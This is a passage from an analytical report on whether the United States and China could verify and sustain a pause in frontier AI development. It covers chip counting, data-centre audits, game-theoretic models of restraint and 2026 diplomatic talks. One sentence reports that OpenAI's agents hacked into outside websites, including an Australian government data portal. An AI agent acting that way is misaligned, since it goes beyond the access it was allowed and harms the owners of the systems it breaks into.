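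A threat of sabotage requires a government to know more about its rival's training runs than a treaty does. Inspectors of a pause only have to establish that a forbidden run is taking place. Under MAIM both states may train models, so a government has to judge which run would give its rival a decisive advantage, perhaps before the rival's own engineers know. The evidence would come largely from spies, so a government that revealed it to justify an attack could lose its source. If it kept the evidence secret, it might look like the aggressor.

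Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and want inspection and transparency alongside espionage. A state that was not seeking dominance would have a reason to let its rival inspect its data centres, because inspection could prevent a mistaken attack. But inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn how to disable it, so a state that takes the threat of sabotage more seriously has more reason to hide the sites its rival most needs to see.

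Under a treaty, a state that refuses to let inspectors in breaks a promise, and its rival can take the refusal as a warning. A state that has made no such promise can hide a project without breaking any rule. Its rival learns much less from the secrecy, because a state would have reason to hide either a defensive programme or a bid for dominance.

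## What an inspector could and could not see of a training run

A state needs to know something about its rival's training runs whether it wants to agree to a pause, keep a lead or threaten sabotage. According to Harack, no state can reliably follow every computation in a rival's data centres from outside, even with spies and hackers. Inspectors with access to those data centres could learn much more. Harack judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

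### What leaves a trace

The physical side of AI is the easiest to watch. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale development needs clusters of chips big enough to detect, and that inspectors can measure how much computing those chips can do. Chips also can't be copied the way data and algorithms can, so governments can restrict who has them.

A training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 100 days. This assumes that each H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a standard unit, averages 40% of its top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. Someone would also have to buy the chips, find a building and hire people to run it.

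Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and these are much harder to spot. A trillion weights, at one byte each, fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a new training method may fit on a page. An inspector also couldn't tell from outside whether a building that draws 40 megawatts was serving customers or training a forbidden model.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) dates research on this problem to a paper published in 2020, a month before the release of GPT-3. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model held in their memory so that inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's training records. Baker (2023) drew on nuclear verification and, as Gan notes, stressed quick detection and rules that change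 with the technology.

### Plan A's inspection scheme

The AI Futures Project's Plan A contains one of the most detailed inspection schemes. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and each side opens its research to the other.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how the two countries would get control of the chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments could tell those firms to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Sales records would help trace the chips already in use, most of which are in data centres too large to hide easily. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. Each country would then move its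 chips to licensed sites that the other's auditors could visit.

The licensing rules resemble those for other regulated goods. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists registration and inspections for factories and buyers, government permission for resales, and strict cybersecurity for data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

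The layers of such a scheme cover different gaps.

| Layer | What it can find | What it misses | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and sales records | Chips that a factory sold but nobody declared | Chips that left the records before the agreement | Usable now | Total computing capacity |
| Chip counts | Declared chips that have moved | Chips at unknown sites | Usable now, with access | Where the chips are |
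| Data-centre audits | Hidden machines, cables or power supplies | What the chips compute | Usable now, with access | Layout and weak points of the site |
| Checks on computations | Forbidden training on declared chips | Anything on undeclared chips | Early pilots | Model designs and customer data |
| Satellites and intelligence | Large undeclared sites | Small sites and the purpose of large ones | In use now | The watching state's sources |
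| Interviews and whistleblowers | Intentions and secret research | Small, loyal teams | Quick to set up | Whatever the staff know |

### Counting the chips

A declaration of compute is useful only if inspectors can check it against other records, and the present records are poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute.

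Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China. Epoch AI estimates that this is about a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself, which implies roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources. China's total at the end of 2025 could have been anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million. If China had declared 1.5 million, an American official could not have told from these estimates whether the declaration was complete or left out nearly half of the total.

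The owners of a company that imports chips can be as hard to trace as the chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It found a network of owners who may have ties to China. C4ADS used six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly named in documents and trade data, so it thinks its findings almost certainly understate how many chips were diverted.

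This is good evidence for the sceptics, but it concerns a system that operates without China's cooperation. The United States has been trying to trace chips through countries and companies that have reasons to hide them. Under a treaty, inspectors could question the Chinese buyer as well as the American seller, and visit the building where the chips were supposed to be. They would still struggle to trace chips whose paper trail had ended before the treaty began. A government that intended to cheat would presumably want to leave those chips undeclared.

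The count could be better for chips not yet sold. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled chip changes hands, and that chip designers add software that would let owners prove a chip was not in China.

For chips already in declared data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours starting with on-site inspections. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. This is simpler than checking a chip's location remotely, which depends on features of the chip itself, and it could begin immediately if the host country let inspectors in.

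### What an audit exposes

The danger that inspectors will learn how to disable a site is part of what Harack calls the transparency-security tradeoff. The tradeoff is hardest for armed forces and intelligence agencies, because they use AI for work they want to hide even when it breaks no rule.

Harack suggests that governments keep AI data centres away from other secret equipment, so that a later inspection would reveal less. Governments could also build a military data centre in shipping containers, let the other side inspect and seal it, and then move it to an undisclosed location while monitoring continues. The rival would know what the machines were doing but not where to target them. This would partly address the worry that inspection helps saboteurs, though Harack presents it as a subject for research, not a working method.

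### Telling training from ordinary use

Cameras can show that 29,000 chips are still in a building, but not what they are computing. Training usually causes far more traffic between machines than answering customers does, because the chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights and exchange the changes. The weights stay fixed when a model answers a customer.

Inspectors could limit that traffic. If each rack, or cabinet of machines, could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full set of changes to a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. Sending text to customers needs much less capacity. But some training methods exchange changes less often or in compressed form, and there is little evidence of how well they work for the largest models, so it is hard to say how much a limit on traffic would slow a forbidden run.

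Training has also become harder to distinguish from use. Developers now train models partly on the models' own graded answers, which means that much of the computation behind a new model consists of an older one producing text, as it would for a customer. Safety researchers also retrain models to study them. A ban on all training would probably be easier to check than a pause that allowed training for safety research, but it would stop some of the research the pause was meant to make time for.

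Amodo Design, an engineering firm that develops verification equipment, gives examples of narrower claims that a developer might prove: that certain chips only run finished models, that the model on them has passed particular tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Checking any of these would require less judgement from an inspector than checking a general promise not to advance.

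### Checking a computation without seeing it

Harack describes how inspectors could check such claims without reading a company's secrets. The company gives them a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from a file. The code does not reveal the file, but if the company later presents a different file, the codes will not match. The company enters the original files into a neutral data centre that both countries built and secured together. Programs there test whether the work followed the rules, and the inspectors see only the result.

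Inspectors could get these codes from security features that some leading chips already have, which Harack calls "confidential computing". They could instead attach recording devices to the network cables, which would produce codes for all the traffic. Harack thinks the two approaches could run side by side, so that a fault or a trick in one would not defeat both.

Adding monitoring features to the chips themselves would be slower. Advanced chips are so complex that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it, so a government could not rule out a hidden function. The new chips would also take years to replace enough of the old ones. Devices outside the chips can be simpler, and Harack thinks a focused effort might deploy them in as little as several months. But many questions about the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale remain unanswered.

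*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, assumes even less trust. It treats every chip a country did not make itself as suspect, even after inspection, because neither government will believe that the other's chipmakers are independent of the state. Each side would therefore use its own equipment and compare results with the other. Confidential data would never leave the monitored building. The added equipment would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1%.

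The draft relies on random sampling to keep the work manageable. If forbidden training accounts for 1% of a data centre's records and inspectors examine 300 records chosen at random, the chance that they miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it accounts for 0.01%, they need to examine about 30,000 records to have the same chance of missing it. Sampling works only if every computation leaves a record and the inspectors can recognise a forbidden one. Under those conditions, a state that used a large part of its declared compute for forbidden training would find it difficult to keep that training out of the sample.

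The system would screen millions of computations a day, so if hardware faults caused even one record in a million not to match, inspectors would have a suspicious result every day or so. The draft therefore recommends testing the system for common faults beforehand and agreeing on a series of steps that reveal progressively more information until investigators can tell whether a mismatch came from error or malice.

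### What engineers have tested

These systems are still small pilots. Amodo Design is building one on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It records network traffic and repeats some of the computations to see whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing several methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Both descriptions come from the developers, and a rack is a tiny part of a frontier data centre.

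Inspectors might want to wipe a machine's memory from time to time and reload only approved models, so that nobody could gradually build up a hidden one. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, an early experiment, estimates that this would take about 24 hours for a machine with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, mostly because disks are slow to write. A weekly wipe would put the machine out of use for 14% of the time. Without the disks, the estimate falls to 43 minutes, or 0.4% of the time, but inspectors would need another way to deal with whatever the disks held.

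### Looking for sites that nobody declared

A country can follow the rules at every declared data centre while carrying out a forbidden run somewhere else. States already look for undeclared data centres without asking permission. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat, and analysts can study power use, customs data and large payments. Harack thinks these methods reveal the broad shape of a country's investments and make it harder to submit a false declaration, but reveal little about what a data centre is computing.

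A search of this kind is most useful if a forbidden run needs one very large site. Harack deliberately assumes that developers will instead be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The most powerful gaming graphics cards would also be hard to cover, because they are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips and many more people own them. Exempting them would make an agreement much easier to carry out but leave some AI work outside it.

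Inspectors can learn things from interviews that no photograph shows, such as why a project exists or whether a team has found a better training method. Harack says governments could set up an interview program comparatively quickly. However, staff may lie or reveal unrelated secrets, so Harack would use their testimony alongside other evidence and not as the main support for a treaty.

A secret programme is also more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a programme had a 0.2% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance of exposure within the year would be 86% for a programme with 1,000 people and 18% for one with 100. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a programme, which would make exposure less likely.

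Nobody has measured how long all these methods together would take to find a hidden site. Under the assumptions of Gan's model, monitoring must find one within 31 months on average to deter cheating, but no field test supports that figure. Several weak methods can still be more effective together. If four methods each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a secret programme within a year, there would be a 34% chance that at least one succeeded, slightly more than Gan's example requires. The chances would not actually be independent, since a state careful enough to hide a building would probably also choose its staff with care.

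### How much compute could stay hidden

Plan A estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, as quoted in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and the United States' side of the plan are carried out competently. The range is an 80% interval, so the planners see a one-in-five chance that the figure lies outside it. They also say that team members had different intuitions and that they remain very uncertain.

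Astral Codex Ten uses a similar figure to assure readers that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be inspected. That does not follow if the percentage refers to the world's compute. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4% of the world's compute would equal 14% of China's.

The median estimate of hidden chips is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find some of them. At 40% of full speed, that many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two days. Even if inspectors traced 98.5% of chips, the hidden remainder could break almost any absolute limit set near that level.

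The planners are reassured by how little of the world's compute the hidden project would have. In their scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, more than 130 times as many as the project. They therefore expect the project to progress slowly, and Astral Codex Ten reports their calculation that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

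That calculation depends on what else the hidden project can get. Better algorithms could leak to it, so Plan A restricts research into them. The planners also want the agreement to start before AI can automate programming, since a hidden project that began with stronger models would be much more worrying. Catching up is also harder for a covert project while the declared projects keep advancing than it would be during the planned halt, when they would stop.

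### How efficiency loosens a compute limit

Even with a perfect count of chips, an inspector could not tell how capable a model they could train, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and efficiency then rises threefold a year. The table shows how many H100s, running for 100 days as before, it would take to match the best model the treaty allowed on the day of signing.

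| Years after signing | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 14 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 | 0.2 MW |

The limit loosens over time in two ways. After three years, a developer could obey it and still train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations at signing, 27 times the limit. A run that once needed a large data centre would also fit in part of an ordinary one, where satellites and power records would be of little help to inspectors. Newer chips would further reduce the space it needs.

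The rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly efficiency gain of about 2.8 times (range 1.8 to 5.3). Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 6 at the slow end and about 150 at the fast end. The estimate uses models released up to 2023, before AI systems did much of the research, so the present rate may be higher.

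Treaty members could lower the limit each year, but they would have to guess how quickly. Lowering it too slowly would make forbidden capability legal, while lowering it too quickly would shut down harmless work. They could also restrict research on efficiency, as Plan A does, though this kind of activity leaves the fewest traces.

To get these gains, a secret programme could use published methods, but it would have to steal unpublished ones or find them through its own experiments, which take chips and skilled people. If the pause slowed research in the declared laboratories, there would also be fewer new methods to steal. The threefold yearly gain is therefore more likely to continue if research carries on as now than if both governments restrict it, but nobody has tried such a restriction.

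### What more work could and could not fix

With the right equipment and access, inspectors could verify much of what they cannot verify today, including compliance with rules about computations in known data centres. Amodo Design reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The Institute for Progress recommends that a government centre and industry jointly build prototypes, test hardware and eventually a fully verifiable data centre.

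Estimates of how long this would take depend on what counts as ready. Astral Codex Ten says that Plan A's monitoring tools are one to two years away, and discloses that its author has recommended grants to organisations working on them. Harack estimates five years, but also writes of "a few years" if governments try hard. If the tools take two years and the agreement is to begin in 2029, full-scale work has to start by 2027. Harack expects AI computations to remain largely unverifiable without the political will to install the tools.

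More engineering would not remove every gap. Inspectors can confirm that a particular data centre follows the rules, but they cannot confirm that no other data centre exists, because that would mean searching everywhere. They can only make a hidden one less likely. They also cannot verify that nobody has thought of a better algorithm. For AI in weapons and other mobile devices, Harack expects verification to remain limited even after five years of effort, because the devices move around and armed forces do not want outsiders to examine them.

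Small training runs could eventually escape inspection too. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once someone can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware, states that do not trust each other can no longer reach an agreement, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. If training efficiency triples each year, the 29,000-chip run in the example would need only about 1,000 chips after three years, which is less time than Harack allows for building the inspection system.

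## Whether repeated dealings and partial monitoring produce restraint

Two states that cannot fully monitor each other might still hold back if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that breaks a pause this year faces its rival's response in later years. This is the main reason game theorists give for thinking a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race.

### How the future can restrain a state

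Suppose that Abraham and colleagues' one-shot example were repeated every year, and that each state received 6 if both paused, 6.6 if it alone raced, 5 if both raced and 3.4 if it alone paused. Suppose also that both states follow a strategy called a grim trigger, in which each pauses until either one breaches, and then both race for good. A state that cheats gains 0.6 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year.

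Whether the later losses deter a country from cheating depends on δ, the weight it gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. A low δ can reflect impatience or a high chance that the game will end. The later losses are worth δ ÷ (1 − δ) in total, so the country does not gain by cheating if δ is at least 0.375. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the general threshold as g ÷ (1 + g), where g is the gain from cheating divided by the difference in payoff between a mutual pause and a mutual race.

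The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. For the same reason, racing every year is also an equilibrium, so repeated dealings make restraint possible but do not guarantee it.

Repeated dealings cannot produce restraint if both states know which year is the last. In that year, both race because neither can punish cheating later. Both foresee this, so cheating in the year before brings no extra punishment, and they race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Restraint therefore requires that neither state know when the dealings will end. A pause with a published restart date has this weakness, although a state that cheats in the last few weeks gains little because its rival is about to resume.

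### When one success ends the game

The threat of later punishment may do little to deter a state from cheating its way to AGI, because that state might never have to face its rival on equal terms again. This differs from cheating on a trade quota, where the state faces the same rival the next year.

Abraham and colleagues adapt the repeated game so that it ends when AGI arrives. In each round, each country chooses between the baseline and acceleration. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and the game continues. With probability 1 − p, it arrives and the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot model. Each round without AGI brings interim returns from incremental progress: C to each country if both choose the baseline, D to each if both accelerate, and F to a country that accelerates alone.

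If each country has to fix its choice for good at the start, joint restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The term in square brackets is the net gain from breaking a mutual pause in the one-shot model. It equals 0.6 in the example. When this gain is positive, a country holds back only if it earns more in the meantime by holding back than by advancing alone, which seems unlikely for an economy that sells AI.

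Abraham and colleagues then let the countries punish a breach with permanent racing. After cancelling the terms common to both sides, their condition for joint restraint is

c + (p ÷ (1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is the loss from a breach. It consists of the danger that a race creates when AGI arrives, plus the difference in interim returns over p ÷ (1 − p) rounds, the expected number before AGI. The right side is the gain. If AGI arrives in the round of the breach, the cheater has a better chance of being first. If it does not, the cheater gets one round of higher interim returns.

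The table shows how much better off a state is keeping the agreement than breaking it. It uses the same values as before (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3, c = 1) and, for illustration, sets D at 0.4 and F at 0.7.

| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Restraint earns more than racing in the meantime (C = 0.5) | Restraint earns less (C = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.54 | −1.27 |
| 10% | 1.47 | −0.33 |
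| 20% | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −0.37 |

The middle column illustrates Abraham and colleagues' finding that, if restraint earns more than racing before AGI arrives, it is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. When AGI seems distant, a government that cheats risks many rounds of higher returns for a small chance of winning immediately. As both governments come to believe that AGI is near, each has less to lose by cheating and a better chance of winning, and the agreement fails once the chance of arrival exceeds about 59% per round.

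This is awkward for advocates of a pause, who often argue that it is urgent because AGI is close. If both governments accept that argument, each has a reason to doubt that the other will comply. The argument helps only if it also raises their estimate of the danger. If c were 2, restraint would hold in the middle column however soon AGI was due.

The last column shows how much the result depends on what the states earn while they hold back. If faster development brings better products and higher revenue, a long wait favours racing. When AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, the states expect 19 rounds of lower returns, which outweigh the danger, and both would rather race than hold back together. Revenue from AI makes this case at least as plausible as the other.

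Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that p might change as knowledge accumulates. If AGI becomes more likely every year, both states may be able to foresee the year in which restraint will stop being in their interest. That year would work like a known last round, and the agreement could unravel backward from there. This is less likely if the states have only a vague idea of when that year will come.

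### How long a breach can go unnoticed

In this model, each state learns what the other did at the end of every round, so a round lasts as long as a state needs to notice a breach and respond. If interim returns are the same whatever the states do, the condition reduces to (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c. In the example, restraint holds if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds is below 1 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5%.

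| Chance that AGI arrives within a year | Longest undetected breach that still does not pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3 years |
| 20% | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 17 months |
| 90% | 5 months |

These times are generous because they assume that the cheat's advantage disappears as soon as its rival also accelerates. A real cheat would keep the models and methods it had developed in secret. If that head start lasted, the rival would have to respond sooner, which is why Gan measures the response window by the time the follower needs to overtake.

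### Responding to a signal that may be wrong

Because some reports of cheating are false alarms, a government has to decide how many bad reports to tolerate. Suppose a report on the rival arrives each round and is right 90% of the time. If the government resumes development after the first bad report, it has a 65% chance of abandoning an honest partner within ten rounds. If it waits for two bad reports in a row, the chance falls to 8%, but then a rival that cheats for only one round will usually escape punishment.

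One unpunished breach is a small loss in most repeated games, but it may be a large one in a race that could end in any round. A state therefore has reason to be less tolerant of suspected breaches, and it will end more pauses when the other side has not cheated.

The problem is harder if each state keeps its reports to itself, as Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) explain in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Suppose the United States is confident that China is complying and would punish any breach, but American spies then report that China has cheated. Washington has reason to doubt a single report that contradicts what it already believes. China has not seen the report, so it would mistake an American response for an unprovoked breach and retaliate. Washington therefore does better to ignore the report, but if it did so every time, China would be free to cheat.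 The equilibria that theorists have found for this case require players to randomise in complicated ways.

A joint inspectorate whose reports both governments saw would ease this problem, because each would know when the other had grounds to respond. It could not make up for reports that contained too little information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in any equilibrium of a repeated game with imperfect monitoring,

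gain from cheating ≤ √[(δ ÷ (1 − δ)) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

The gain and the variance are averages over the course of the game. Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals. If inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of honest states and correctly accuse 32% of cheats, detectability is about 1.5. If they accuse only 6% of cheats, it falls to about 0.002. To compensate, δ ÷ (1 − δ) would have to be about 700 times larger. The limit applies even if a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately advises each player what to do.

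Applied to AI, the formula implies that two states can maintain restraint despite poor monitoring only if they expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. If they think AGI will soon end those dealings, they need better monitoring, and they may need it just as more efficient training makes programmes easier to hide.

### What people do in laboratories

Experimenters imitate an open-ended game by continuing it after each round with a probability that the players know. When a game ends, the players start another, usually with a new partner. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people cooperated significantly more in these games than in games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length.

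Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. All the participants could see exactly what their partners had done. By their seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round if the chance of another round (δ) was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 14% if it was not. So even when monitoring was perfect and lasting cooperation was possible, about half defected in the first round.

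A stricter threshold for δ, (g + ℓ) ÷ (1 + g + ℓ), predicts cooperation better. Here ℓ is the loss from cooperating alone, on the same scale as g. Above this threshold, cooperation is worthwhile for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow a grim trigger or always defect. In the example with recurring payoffs, ℓ is 1.6, which raises the required δ from 0.375 to 0.69. Between those two values, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in a single round. Fear of pausing alone can therefore prevent restraint even when the threat of punishment is strong enough to deter cheating.

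In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied what happens when players make mistakes. They recruited 384 people at Harvard, who earned $22 on average. Each game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after every round, and a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. The partner saw the resulting move but not whether the player had intended it.

With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, people cooperated 78% of the time when there were no errors, 82% when the computer reversed one choice in 16, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. People were also more tolerant of defection when errors were possible. In the games with the highest error rate where cooperation could be an equilibrium, 63% to 77% of players cooperated straight after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors.

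A reversed choice resembles an accidental breach more than a false report, because the partner sees what actually happened. Aoyagi and colleagues tested false reports in games that had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. Some players saw their partner's exact choice, while others saw a signal of it that was right 90% of the time. In some of the games with signals, both partners saw both signals, and in others each saw only the signal about the other.

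People cooperated at comparable rates in all three versions. They adapted to the unreliable signals by waiting longer before punishing. This result counts against any claim that states cannot cooperate unless they can observe each other's actions clearly.

However, other experiments that Aoyagi and colleagues cite found that noise did harm. In one, players earned less as a shared signal became noisier. In another, they cooperated more when private signals were 90% accurate than when they were 60% accurate. People seem to cope with a modest error rate but not a high one. A 90% accurate report on the rival in every round is also much better than what inspectors could promise for an undeclared data centre.

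Real firms with more at stake have tried to monitor their partners. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on price-fixing cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to share their sales figures.

### From students to governments

In these experiments, the prospect of future rounds increases cooperation more once participants have learned from playing many games. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% would increase cooperation from 49% to 62% in a person's first game, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. The United States and China have dealt with each other on many other matters, but they cannot practice the race to AGI repeatedly, so their position may be closer to the first game.

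The stakes in these experiments differ from those of an AI race in kind as well as size. A student who tolerates a defection loses a few cents and can punish the next one. Cheating in these games never brings a lasting victory, so the experiments cannot show whether people would be equally tolerant if it could. Unlike most participants, governments can also negotiate, explain a suspicious finding and pay for better inspections.

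The laboratory evidence is therefore more useful for testing the general theory than for predicting what two governments would do. It supports the theory's claim that the prospect of future dealings can sustain cooperation, and it shows that cooperation can survive moderately unreliable information.

### What language models choose

Cobben and colleagues put 15 language models in the position of the players, giving them 1,535 written scenarios, of which 490 were prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

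When the same model played both sides of the prisoner's dilemmas, both players cooperated 47% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures cover many kinds of risk, not just arms races. When the models received only the payoffs, without a story, they defected about 91% of the time. An official who asked a model whether to honour a pause might therefore get opposite advice depending on the model and how the official described the problem.

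Telling the models that a trusted mediator had recommended an action raised the share of best joint outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points. But letting the models exchange messages before playing Chicken raised the rate of mutual disaster from 6% to 26%, because they often went ahead when they expected the other side to yield.

Each scenario called for a single choice, so the results don't show whether repetition or better monitoring would make the models more cooperative. The results may also soon be out of date, since the providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before the researchers could repeat their tests. They also don't show how a government would act, because its leaders could reject a model's advice.

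## What Washington and Beijing say and do about slowing down

Neither government has published how it ranks a mutual pause, a mutual race and advancing alone. Outsiders must infer this from official statements, agreements and chip policies. By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. The published accounts of their meetings record no agreement to slow development.

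### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Xi Jinping seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel between the two capitals. But four people who attended the 2024 talks in Geneva told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

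In November 2024, in Peru, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but said the new team did not seem particularly interested.

That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries. Many people in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, officials said there had been quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

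This alarm may not make a pause more attractive. A government that sees what a rival's model can break into may worry more about losing control of such models, but it may also worry more about not having one. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the first worry raises the danger, c, and the second raises the reward for racing.

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent chaired the dialogue. When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or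 what each side would tell the other.

The two governments described these outcomes similarly, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, though the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese foreign ministry used only "AI". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

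Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the official Xinhua account in Global Times (2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

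UDN reported that the two sides had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the round was due later that month. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why these agreements were easier than a pause

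Each government has its own reasons not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and would probably keep that rule even if its rival broke it. The rule therefore does not create a prisoner's dilemma, and keeping it does not show that a state would also keep an AI pause.

The understanding on military decisions is a harder test, because a state that waited for human approval could lose time to one that did not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries. But the understanding limits only how armed forces use AI, so both states could honour it while racing to superintelligence. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

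An incident channel is also useful to states that intend to keep racing. OpenAI's agents have hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a similar incident between the United States and China was not a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

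The talks could help a pause indirectly. In a trust dilemma, each government has to know that the other also fears losing control. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. If Chinese officials explained what they feared and how they came to fear it, American officials would have more evidence of those fears than a summit statement gives them.

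Specialists don't expect the talks to go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### How much a statement can reveal

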